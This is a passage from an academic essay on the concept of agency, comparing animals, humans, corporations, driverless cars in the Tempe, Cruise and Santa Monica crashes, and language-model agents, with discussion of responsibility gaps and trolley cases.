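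A profile also depends on who chose its dimensions. Chai and Railton focus on problem-solving, and none of their seven capacities covers whether a system's goals serve the system itself, so their profile would leave out one of the main differences between a bacterium and a thermostat. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an Alignment Forum essay, has a different list of eight dimensions and points out that a satellite navigation system is somewhat goal-directed but has no drive to preserve itself.

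In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2025) describes an agency profile with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy (starting one's own behaviour and learning from the world), efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality, by which he means acting for reasons. He makes goal-directedness a precondition for the rest. A robot that chose all its movements at random would start them itself and might knock things over, but Dung would not call it an agent, because it has no goals to pursue independently. He thinks the other four dimensions are conceptually independent of one another.

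Dung also explains when we may still say that one system has more agency than another. It must score at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. An adult human passes this test against a lizard. But suppose two systems had scores that varied independently on all five dimensions, with no ties. The chance that one of them would come out ahead on all five is

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16

so in fifteen cases out of sixteen, neither would outrank the other. Real animals are probably easier to rank, because their capacities tend to go together. Dung expects planning, for instance, to rise with general intelligence. The more strongly the capacities are correlated, the more a set of profiles will look like a ladder, and only research on many species can tell us how strong the correlations are.

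### One property for all agents

In *Agency as a functional kind*, Majid Davoody Beni (2026, *Mind & Language*) argues that agents do have something essential in common, the ability to model the outcomes of their possible actions. A functional kind is a group of things, such as clocks, that belong together because of what they do, whatever they are made of. Davoody Beni calls the shared ability "super-explanatory" because it explains many other features of agents, much as the number of protons in a gold atom explains most of the other features that pieces of gold share. A creature that can model what would happen if it jumped can also choose between jumping and climbing, plan several moves ahead and notice when a jump turns out worse than expected. Several of Chai and Railton's capacities would then have a common explanation.

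*Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024), an earlier article that Beni wrote with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, sets out the idea in more detail. It builds on Friston's free energy principle, which describes self-organising systems as keeping the surprise of their observations low. If a system's model gives an observation probability p, the surprise is −ln p. Free energy is never lower than the surprise, so a system that reduces its free energy keeps its surprise within limits.

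Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.9 to being warm and 0.1 to being cold. Being warm has a surprise of 0.11 and being cold has a surprise of 2.30. An animal that responds only to the present moves when it is cold. An animal with a model of the future can also work out that it would have an 80 per cent chance of being warm on a certain rock and a 30 per cent chance if it stayed put:

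Rock: 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 2.30 ≈ 0.55

Stay: 0.3 × 0.11 + 0.7 × 2.30 ≈ 1.64

The animal goes to the rock, where the expected surprise is lower. The full theory also includes how much the animal would learn from an action, but this doesn't change the difference between the two animals. According to Beni and Friston, the weather and evolution can both be treated mathematically as minimising free energy at each moment, but neither models the consequences of actions it might take. They also distinguish planning from a thermostat's negative feedback.

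This picks out an important group of systems, and whether something belongs to it is a factual question that evidence such as the recordings from rats at forks in a maze can help answer. But the group seems too small to contain all agents. It would exclude *E. coli*, since we have no evidence that the bacterium models what would happen if it tumbled, even though its swimming meets the conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009. The group is also too varied for membership in it to explain everything we want to know about agency. A chess program and a person deciding whether to break a promise both model the outcomes of their actions, but only the person owes anyone an explanation.

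Beni and Friston use the phrase "genuine agency" for want of a better word and don't suggest that simpler kinds of goal-directedness are fake. Read this way, their proposal marks one major step in a ladder or one very informative dimension of a profile, so people who favour either view could accept it.

### How much depends on the describer

Dennett thought we can predict the same thing in three ways. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and goals to it and work out what it would be rational for it to do. Hardly anyone can predict a chess program's moves from its circuits, but a player can predict many of them by assuming it wants to protect its queen.

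For Dennett, a system has goals if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well. Tomczyk (2025), in *I Act Therefore I Live*, takes him to hold that an observer ascribes autonomy to a system to explain and predict what it does, and that it is pointless to ask whether the autonomy is authentic. Goals are still not a matter of taste, because someone who attributes goals to the chess program will predict its moves better than someone who doesn't, and the pattern that makes this possible was there before anyone noticed it. Dung reads Dennett in this way and uses the idea to define his lowest degree of goal-directedness. The intentional stance also works on a thermostat, but we learn nothing from it that we couldn't learn from the thermostat's design.

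A group of researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, have taken the describer's role further. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can judge whether something is an agent only relative to a reference frame, a set of prior choices that they consider arbitrary. They start from four conditions, adapted mainly from the 2009 definition, and argue that each requires such a choice:

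- An agent has a boundary. But we could draw the boundary around a person with a stick so as to include the stick or leave it out.
- An agent is the source of its actions. But whether a causal model contains such a source depends on which variables we put into the model.
- An agent has a goal. But we can attribute some goal to anything, even a rock, which might have the goal of rolling downhill.
- An agent adapts. But if a fixed rule links each situation to an action, we can call the system adaptive because its actions change, or not adaptive because the rule stays the same.

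A result from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn to maximise a reward, supports the point about goals. Researchers often try to infer the reward a system is pursuing from its behaviour. The hypothesis that the reward is always zero is consistent with any behaviour, because every way of behaving would then earn the maximum reward. We need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to rule it out.

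Abel and colleagues are right that behaviour alone doesn't determine a goal. But their conditions are weaker than the 2009 conditions, which require an agent to produce its own boundary and its own standard of success. A rock does neither, however we describe it. We still have some choice, such as whether to count a spider's web as part of the spider, but far fewer answers are reasonable than their argument suggests.

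The choice of frame is also probably not arbitrary. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, and both statements are true whatever anyone thinks. Likewise, once we have chosen a frame for agency, whether a system meets the conditions is a matter of fact. Abel and colleagues suggest, following Dennett, that we might choose frames by how well they predict and explain. That criterion would rule out the frame in which a rock wants to roll downhill, because it predicts nothing that gravity doesn't. Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition and proof for later work, so some facts about agency may still turn out to be the same in every reasonable frame.

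### Higher capacities without lower ones

A chess program doesn't fit the order of the five cases in the table. It compares possible moves before making one, but it has no goals of its own in the sense that a bacterium does. If having such goals is a rung on the ladder, the program has skipped it. A defender of the ladder could reply that it describes how living things acquired their capacities, and that engineers can copy a higher capacity without copying the earlier ones. That seems right, but then the order is partly a fact about evolution and doesn't follow from what choosing is.

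People with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but can move little except their eyes, are a different sort of exception. Dung says they score high on every other dimension but lack efficacy. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby composed a book by blinking while an assistant recited the alphabet. His case shows that planning and reflection can survive when someone has lost almost all power to affect the world unaided. It doesn't show that they could have developed without that power. Bauby also still had some control over the text, because he could correct his assistant when she guessed a wrong word.

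The most interesting exception comes from Tomasello's own account. He thinks great apes can check their own decisions but don't form joint goals. He also thinks that children form joint goals at 9 to 12 months, about two years before they can check their decisions. If he is right about both, checking doesn't require sharing goals, and sharing goals doesn't require checking. The ladder then divides after the rung of choosing. Of the sixteen combinations of our four capacities, with sharing goals in place of answering to others, six remain possible:

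- none of them
- steering
- steering and choosing
- steering, choosing and checking
- steering, choosing and sharing goals
- all four

Even so, the kinds of agency are far from independent. The fork also depends on claims that other researchers dispute, since some chimpanzees seem to protest against free-riders and some infants seem to monitor their own mistakes. The branches may also rejoin at a higher level, because collective agency appears at about the same age as the metacognitive tier, and a child who judges her own conduct by the group's rules may well need both.

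### Crows and octopuses

Birds and octopuses offer a separate test because any advanced control they evolved independently need not have followed the same order. Dung names scrub jays, members of the crow family, as an example of animals that can plan. Raby and colleagues (2007) let jays learn that they would get breakfast in one compartment of their cage but not in another. One evening, the birds unexpectedly received nuts that they could store. The jays stored more nuts in the compartment without breakfast, although they had never had a chance to learn that storing food there was useful.

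The crow family also shows some signs of checking. Watanabe, Grodzinski and Clayton (2014) let scrub jays watch through peepholes as people hid food, and the birds watched for longer through the peepholes that gave them information they would need to find it. Goto and Watanabe (2012) found that large-billed crows could apparently judge whether they had just answered a memory test correctly, but not whether they were about to. As with apes, a feeling of uncertainty might explain such results. Seed, Clayton and Emery (2008) found that pairs of rooks pulled a string together to get food but didn't wait for a partner who arrived late. If these findings hold up, the crow family resembles great apes as Tomasello describes them, able to plan and perhaps to check but not to form joint goals.

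Octopuses are harder to place. Their last common ancestor with us was probably a small worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. Finn, Tregenza and Norman (2009) saw veined octopuses carry halves of coconut shells across the seabed and later hide in them. This might be planning, though hermit crabs also carry their shelters. Octopuses are also unusual in having most of their nerve cells in their arms. Sumbre and colleagues (2001) cut the connection between an arm and the brain and found that the arm still extended almost normally when stimulated. But Gutnick and colleagues (2011) found that octopuses could learn to guide an arm through a maze to visible food. So the arms control much of their own movement, and the whole animal can direct them. This is compatible with one tier supervising another, but a ladder can't show how far the lower tier is divided among the animal's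 parts. A profile could include this as an additional dimension.

Tomasello's historical claim concerns only the lineage that led to humans. Evidence about octopuses couldn't refute it, just as evidence about insect wings couldn't refute an account of how birds came to fly. If crows independently evolved choosing and then checking, that would suggest that the order is more than an accident of our ancestry. If some species checked its decisions without imagining alternatives, the order would not be necessary, but our ancestors might still have followed it. His history would be harder to defend if birds and mammals had inherited an executive tier from a shared ancestor.

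On present evidence, the order holds fairly well among animals up to choosing and then branches, but machines need not follow it. A profile can describe all these cases, but to explain why certain capacities so often occur together, we also need the dependencies between them.

### An argument that changes its meaning midway

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner scratches a table leg, and someone argues as follows:

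1. This robot is an agent.
2. Agents are responsible for what they do.
3. So this robot is responsible for the scratch.

The first premise is true if "agent" means something with a low profile of the kind Chai and Railton describe. The second premise is plausible only if "agent" means someone who can recognise reasons and answer for her conduct. No single sense makes both premises acceptable, so the argument is an equivocation and its conclusion doesn't follow.

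The error is easy to make because fields use the word differently. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium in Canada, notes that AI researchers often describe agents without assuming that they have subjective experience or robust moral responsibility. Tomczyk contrasts this with the analytic tradition in philosophy, in which a "full-blooded" agent can evaluate its motives and so deserve credit or blame. People can also make the mistake in reverse. A baby is not responsible for what she does, but it doesn't follow that her reaching for a toy merely happens to her.

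Keeping several senses of the word "agent" has drawbacks. If it can mean nearly anything, calling something an agent may tell us nothing, as DiFrisco and Gawne objected in the case of bacteria. People can also seem to disagree when they are using different definitions. For example, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, while Dung attributes goals to many of them. But Dung requires only a pattern that helps us predict behaviour, whereas Formosa and colleagues require more than the pursuit of programmed objectives.

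The best reply is to replace the word "agent" with the capacity it stands for. We can ask whether the robot adjusts to obstacles, compares routes or recognises that scratching furniture is wrong, and these questions have answers even if "Is it an agent?" doesn't. We lose only the convenience of a single verdict, and if someone needs one for a particular purpose, such as deciding whom to blame, we can usually tell from that purpose which capacities matter.

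Some disagreements about agency will remain after everyone has defined their terms. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, compares agency to art because people continually contest the nature of both. Two critics may agree on every fact about a urinal in a gallery and still disagree about whether it is art, because they disagree about what matters in art. Similarly, people who agree on everything a psychopath can do may disagree about whether he is a full moral agent. Listing his capacities more carefully wouldn't settle their dispute, but it would show them that they disagree about values.

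### Legal agency

A company can own a building, sign a contract and be a defendant, but it doesn't fit anywhere on the ladder from steering to moral control. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, treats legal agency as a separate kind. A legal person has rights or duties under the law. Legal agency is the further ability to create, change or end rights and duties through one's actions. A newborn baby, for example, is a legal person who can inherit a house but lacks the legal agency to sell it.

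Fourie classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. He considers three of them conventional: the moral agency of an adult, the legal agency of an adult, and the legal agency of a corporation. Three are contested, including the moral agency of a nation and that of a corporation. The two most controversial are the legal and the moral agency of a non-human individual, such as an animal or an AI system. The typology covers only moral and legal agency, so it can't replace an account of simpler kinds of control, such as the kind a lizard has when it catches a fly.

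Legal agency depends little on inner control, since a corporation can sue and be sued whether or not it has intentions of its own. The philosopher Peter French argued that it does have them, because its rules and chain of command turn the acts of individuals into a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez replied that only a corporation's members have real intentions and that actions always begin with them.

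For human beings, the law does take inner control into account. It limits the legal agency of children and of people with severe mental impairments because they may not understand what they are agreeing to. But the legal power to make an agreement is distinct from the ability to understand it. In many countries, a seventeen-year-old who understands every clause of a contract can't fully bind herself by signing it, yet she can once she turns eighteen, even if nothing in her mind has changed.

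## Vehicles that swerve: which kinds of control they have

When a driverless car leaves its lane to avoid a cyclist, people who see it will probably say that the car decided to swerve. Whether they are right depends on what happened inside the car before it swerved.

### One swerve in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, when a cyclist falls off 18 metres ahead and lies partly across its lane. The car's cameras and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detect a new shape on the road. Software classifies the shape as a cyclist and predicts that he will still be lying there in two seconds. A planner then generates possible paths and scores each one.

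One path is to stay in the lane and brake. The car takes half a second to sense, classify, plan and apply the brakes, and it covers 6.9 metres in that time. If it then slows by 7 metres a second every second (7 m/s²), it needs another

13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 13.8 metres

to stop. That makes about 21 metres in all, so the car can't stop in time. It has 11.1 metres left for braking and will hit the cyclist at

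√(13.9² − 2 × 7 × 11.1) ≈ 6.2 metres a second, or about 22 km/h.

The other path is to swerve without braking. After the half-second delay, the car will reach the cyclist in 0.8 seconds. If its tyres can push it sideways as hard as the brakes can slow it, it can move about ½ × 7 × 0.8² ≈ 2.2 metres to the left in that time. This is enough to miss him, but it takes the car into the oncoming lane, where a parked lorry may be hiding a pedestrian. If so, the car would hit her at nearly full speed.

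The planner multiplies the probability of each collision by the harm it would do and adds a penalty for leaving the lane. A low score is better:

Brake: 1 × 6 = 6

Swerve: 0.1 × 20 + 1 = 3

The car therefore swerves, using the chosen path as the reference value in a feedback loop like a thermostat's. If the car should be a metre to the left of its old line by now but has moved only 0.8 metres, the controller turns the wheel a little further.

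The result depends on the weights. If the engineers raise the penalty for leaving the lane from 1 to 5, swerving scores 7 and the car brakes. A change in the facts can have the same effect. With the original weights, the car swerves only if 20p + 1 is less than 6, where p is the chance of hitting somebody in the other lane, so it brakes if p is above 0.25. A person watching from the pavement couldn't tell whether the car had braked because it predicted more danger in the other lane or because its makers cared more about staying in lane.

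Real planners compare many paths that combine braking and steering, and repeat the comparison several times a second. If two paths have close scores, the car may start to swerve and then switch to braking halfway. Engineers can add a small penalty for changing plans, which gives the car a crude form of the commitment that Bratman thought people need. However, the car's commitment doesn't come from understanding why it should stick to a plan.

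### Does the planner count as an executive tier?

Tomasello models agency on control systems, and gives thermostats and self-driving cars as examples. Unlike a thermostat, the car in the example scores two actions before performing either. This is an either/or decision in Tomasello's sense, and the evidence for it is better than the evidence for such a decision in any squirrel or toddler, because an engineer can read both scores in the car's records.

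In his model, an executive tier also suppresses the actions it rejects and directs attention. Suppression is easier for a planner than for a baby who sees a toy behind glass, because the planner has no tendency to take a path that scores worse. Whether a car directs attention depends on its design, and it may process every part of the scene in the same way whatever it is evaluating. The planner also covers only the next few seconds of one car's movement. It seems fair to call it a narrow executive tier.

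The car's goals are arguably not its own. Chai and Railton point out that a passenger chooses the destination, and that the system is free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. This matters to theories that require an agent to have intrinsic goals. But the car could still have an executive tier in Tomasello's sense, because his tiers describe how control is organised, not where goals come from.

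A more serious difficulty is that some driving systems have no separate planner. Their makers train a neural network on examples of driving to turn camera images directly into a path. Such a car might swerve just as well without scoring alternative paths, much as a starling can appear to prefer one food without having compared it with another. So we need to know how a particular car works before we can say it compared its options.

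Neither kind of car has a metacognitive tier in the relevant sense. A planner can lower its confidence in a prediction, or slow down when its sensors disagree, but it has no standard for judging whether 20 is the right weight for hitting a pedestrian, and no one can ask it to defend that weight. The people who chose the weights can judge whether they are right and can be asked to defend them.

### Tempe, 2018

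On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path | Response |
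|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her to the right |
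| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Plan no longer works; holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gently |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't planned for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever the label changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, so even after tracking her for more than four seconds, it treated her as something that had just appeared and wasn't moving.

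"The car decided to steer round her" would accurately describe about 0.3 seconds, when the software had a plan to pass to her right, the direction she was walking in. Her movement then made the plan impossible.

The car's software was applying a rule that people at Uber had chosen, so it would be misleading to say that the car decided not to brake. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the system to hold back braking for one second in any emergency that called for very hard braking. After that second, the software could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the collision less severe, the car was to warn the operator and slow gently. The operator, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

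The one-second pause looks a little like checking a decision, since the software was supposed to use it to verify the hazard and calculate another path. But the apes that looked again after seeing conflicting views through two windows seem to have retained some effect of the first view, whereas Uber's software replaced one view with the next. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber later made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the pause. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software classified the woman as a pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the time of the crash. Uber tested many changes together, so we can't tell how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

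Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking might also have saved her, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk across the road, and the braking avoided hitting her in 17. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real figure might have been lower. Still, a simple system that decides only whether to brake may sometimes protect people better than one that predicts paths and plans manoeuvres.

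### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed what happened next using reports that Cruise had commissioned from a law firm and an engineering consultancy.

The taxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and a front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

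Cruise had designed its cars to reach a stable stop after a collision, which could mean moving out of traffic, and the software had wrongly diagnosed a side impact. It is therefore reasonable to say "the car decided to pull over", at least if "decided" means only selecting a manoeuvre to suit a diagnosis. But "the car decided to drag her" is false, because nothing in the software represented a person under the car. Pulling over and dragging her were the same event, as flipping the switch and alerting the burglar were in Davidson's example, but only the first description matches a goal the software was pursuing.

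A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. It had also been tracking a pedestrian just before the collision. Koopman says the car acted as if it had forgotten her. An eight-month-old does better in this respect when lifting a cloth to find a toy the baby can no longer see.

The car eventually stopped because one of its wheels was spinning against the woman's body. The software detected that the car couldn't move normally and entered a restricted mode, without identifying the reason. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). This self-monitoring probably spared her worse injuries, but it covered the car's ability to move and not the decision to move. The engineering consultants accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would have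 investigated before driving on.

### Santa Monica, 2026

A car can also make its most important choice well before an emergency. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and claimed, based on its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time.

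In this case, "the car decided to brake" may describe only a go/no-go decision about whether to brake. Neither Waymo's statement nor the regulator's first announcement established whether the software had compared braking with swerving. The regulator was more interested in the car's speed before the child came into view.

A car travelling just over 1 mph more slowly, and braking equally hard from the same point, would have stopped before reaching the child. Braking at a constant rate over a fixed distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount, in this case about 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is about 15.9. The braking doesn't show whether the software had weighed the risk of a collision when it approached the parked cars or had simply followed a speed limit, which depends on how it was designed.

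### Why a swerve looks like a choice

People attribute goals even to shapes on a screen. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved in and around a rectangle with an opening like a door. When they asked 34 of them to write down what had happened, all but one described the shapes as living things, usually people who chased, fought or hid from one another.

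The habit of seeing goals in moving shapes starts by the age of one. Gergely, Nádasdy, Csibra and Bíró (1995) repeatedly showed one-year-olds a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a large one, then took the barrier away. The infants looked longer when the circle made its usual jump than when it went straight across, even though the straight path was new to them. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, so they seem to have expected the circle to reach its goal by an efficient route. Infants who had never seen the barrier in the way did not look longer at the jump.

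Other cues encourage infants to see a goal. *Infants' Goal Prediction for Simple Action Events* (Elsner and Adam, 2021) reviews experiments with a mechanical claw that picks up a toy. Eleven-month-olds usually just follow the claw with their eyes, but they look ahead to the toy if the claw starts moving by itself, approaches by different routes and has a visible effect on the toy. In a later experiment, a visible effect alone was enough. Researchers still disagree about whether infants in such experiments predict a goal or only where a movement will end.

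A swerving car moves by itself and changes its path around an obstacle. These two cues are reasonable evidence that something is guiding the car, but they don't show what it is, because a planner, a fixed rule or a remote driver could have produced the same path. Adults watching the road can also see that the car could have braked instead, and they may assume that it considered doing so.

Uber's software also attributed goals, but much more crudely. When it labelled an object in a traffic lane a vehicle, it assigned that object the goal of driving along the lane. It assigned no goals to unknown objects. Infants rely heavily on how a thing moves, but the software discarded its record of the woman's earlier movement each time it changed her label, and so lost the best clue to where she was going.

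### Who answers for the swerve

In the invented example, the car chooses between braking and swerving, but it does not choose the weights, so it may not be the only one that chose the swerve. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, write that as cars become more automated, the intentional decision shifts from the driver to the car. They count an action as intentional if it is based on the agent's own beliefs and desires. They also hold that an action performed on someone else's behalf is not fully autonomous, so a taxi's driving would not be fully autonomous, because it is done entirely for others.

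The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The makers of a learning machine can't foresee everything it will do after training, and its users often can't either. So it may cause harm for which we can't fairly blame anyone.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers can say they designed it to make its own choices and warned the army of its limits. The commanding officer can say she didn't order this attack and couldn't have predicted it. The machine can't be punished, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to send such weapons to war, because a just war requires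 somebody to be responsible for the deaths in it.

The Tempe crash isn't a good example of such a gap, because there were several candidates for responsibility. People wrote the rule that delayed braking, and they could foresee roughly what it would do. The NTSB, which investigates causes but doesn't decide legal blame, found fault with several parties. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or lessen the impact. Uber had neither assessed the risks properly nor supervised its operators, Arizona had no proper system for approving such tests, and the woman had crossed illegally in front of the car.

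Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The term fits the operator only partly, since she could have been watching the road. But the NTSB described her inattention as a typical effect of monitoring automation, and said Uber had failed to guard against it.

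The Cruise crash comes closer to what Matthias had in mind. As Koopman recounts, a learned model predicted that the woman would be clear of the taxi's lane by the time it arrived, so the taxi kept accelerating towards the crosswalk as she crossed in front of it. No engineer wrote that prediction, but engineers could foresee that such a model would sometimes be wrong, and they could choose how the car should behave after any collision. A dog's owner may likewise be answerable for a bite she couldn't have predicted in detail, if she knew the dog might bite someone.

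Sven Nyholm defended a related view in "Attributing Agency to Automated Systems" (2018). He accepts that an automated car is a limited kind of agent, because it pursues goals in response to its surroundings and within certain constraints. But it acts together with people and under their direction. They give it its goals, supervise it, and can stop it or change its software. Nyholm compares these people to managers, and thinks we should look among them for those who are responsible.

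This would not be a partnership in Tomasello's sense, because a car can't complain that its passenger has broken a promise or accept that it has broken one itself. Nyholm needs only a weaker kind of collaboration, in which one party directs and the other carries out the task. His view also avoids the equivocation of treating a car's limited agency as moral responsibility.

We can't always tell from Nyholm's suggestion which person is responsible. A private owner may choose the destination, a company may update the software overnight, and a supervisor may be watching several cars. The suggestion is most useful when we ask what each of them could have changed. The Cruise taxi had no passengers and nobody supervising it continuously, and its remote assistants connected only after it had begun to pull over. Nobody at the scene could have stopped it, so we look for responsibility among those who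 let the car move off after a collision without waiting for human approval.

Those people also had to give regulators an honest account of the crash, a duty that only people can have. In the report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California regulator, the law firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. In those meetings, Cruise tried to show a full video of the crash and let it "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and Cruise's representatives didn't point out the dragging. The lawyers didn't find that the representatives had meant to deceive anyone, but did conclude that Cruise had misunderstood its duty to be accountable.

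Some of the responsibility gap may still remain, because we can make a company pay for the harm its car does without finding anyone who deserves to feel guilty about it. It would be fitting to resent a human driver who carelessly swerved into a pedestrian, but not the planner, which can't recognise moral reasons or take responsibility for how it weighs them. The engineers may not be fitting targets either, since each may have made only a small and reasonable contribution.

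### Trolley cases

In a standard trolley case, familiar to philosophers from Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson, a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Many writers have posed similar dilemmas for driverless cars. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. The *Moral Machine* experiment (Awad and colleagues, 2018) collected almost 40 million answers from people around the world to such dilemmas, such as whether to spare the young or the old.

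Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that trolley cases are a poor comparison for emergencies involving these cars. In a trolley case, one person makes a sudden choice between outcomes that are certain, and we set aside who is legally or morally responsible. By contrast, many people decide in advance how a car should respond to an emergency, and they have to deal with risks and consider who is responsible.

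The three crashes support this criticism. None of the cars is known to have weighed one person's life against another's. Uber's software didn't recognise the woman as a pedestrian, Cruise's didn't represent the victim as being under the car, and the main question about Waymo's car was whether it should have been going more slowly. Better classification, memory and caution would have helped all three victims more than an agreed answer to a trolley case.

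Geoff Keeling has defended trolley cases because they isolate moral considerations, as a laboratory experiment isolates causes, and neither has to resemble the outside world to do this. If we want to know whether a car should treat passengers and pedestrians alike, it can help to imagine a case in which nothing else differs. But even if most people agreed on an answer, that wouldn't settle what the car ought to do. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving ruled out choosing between potential victims based on personal features such as age or sex, whatever the public might prefer.

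The invented swerve suggests what each side gets right. Suppose a fleet of identical cars meets that situation 1,000 times. If the cars brake, they hit all 1,000 fallen cyclists at 22 km/h. If they swerve, they spare the cyclists but hit about 100 people in the other lane, much harder. No car faces a choice between known victims, but whoever sets the weights chooses how to distribute injuries between the two groups, and can be asked to justify that choice before any car leaves the factory.

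## Language-model agents: which kinds of control the evidence shows

The planner in a driverless car scores paths with weights engineers have chosen. An agent built on a language model usually gets its task in ordinary words and may take on jobs its makers never thought of. Its records contain plenty of text about what it is doing but no score for each option, so it is harder to tell whether it compared them.

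### A model in a loop

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers in the network, called weights. Developers set these by training the model to predict an enormous amount of text, and then rewarding some of its outputs more than others.

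This produces only text. To make an agent, developers put the model inside another program that can carry out what the text asks for. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks such an agent to find out why the site shows the wrong price for a kettle, and to correct it:

1. The program gives the model the request and a list of tools, such as one that searches files and one that edits them.
2. The model produces a request for a tool, say a search for the word "kettle".
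3. The program runs the search and adds the results to the text.
4. The model takes in the longer text and produces its next request, perhaps to move a decimal point in a file of prices.
5. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer instead of a request, or until the program reaches a limit on the number of steps.

The weights don't change during the task, so in a simple agent the growing text is the only record of what it has tried. If the site still shows the wrong price after the correction, that result is added to the text, and the agent may look for a second copy of the price. This is feedback control with far more plasticity than a thermostat has.

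In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) observes that most current agents can carry out long tasks but begin only after a request, a schedule or some other external trigger. He imagines an assistant that notices three things at once: an urgent warning from the computers at its user's workplace, several messages from relatives about something at a child's school, and a sign that the user has been sitting still for hours. The assistant should probably pass on the warning first and summarise the messages later, unless they are about a child on the way to hospital.

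Whether to act now is a go/no-go decision, the simplest kind in Tomasello's scheme, and a lizard makes one whenever it leaves its hiding place. Language-model agents may therefore be weaker on his lowest tier than on some higher ones. But this weakness isn't built into the design. A developer could run the loop every minute and let the model output either an action or a message that nothing needs doing. A clock would start each check, but the model's output would determine whether the agent acted.

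*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) locates the difference between artificial agents and animals in how their parts fit together. According to the paper, the parts of a brain that predict are not functionally separate from those that control muscles, store memories and process feedback from the senses. The shop's agent does have such a separation, since a developer could replace the model and keep the tools and the stored text. But nobody knows which features of the brain matter for the abilities that artificial agents still lack, because many of those features may be accidents of evolution.

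### Where the goal is held

We can test which part of the system determines the agent's goal by changing one part and keeping the others the same. If the owner asks for a French translation of the page instead, the same model in the same loop does something quite different. So the prompt, the text that sets the task, determines which goal the agent pursues.

But the prompt directs the agent only because of the model's training and the loop that runs it. A model that had only learned to predict text might continue the owner's request with another shopkeeper's complaint, as on a web forum. Further training changes its weights so that it carries out requests. The loop keeps the request in the text at every step. If the program deleted the request halfway through, the model would have only its own earlier steps to work from. Similarly, the number 20 on a thermostat's dial is a reference value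 only because a circuit compares it with the temperature.

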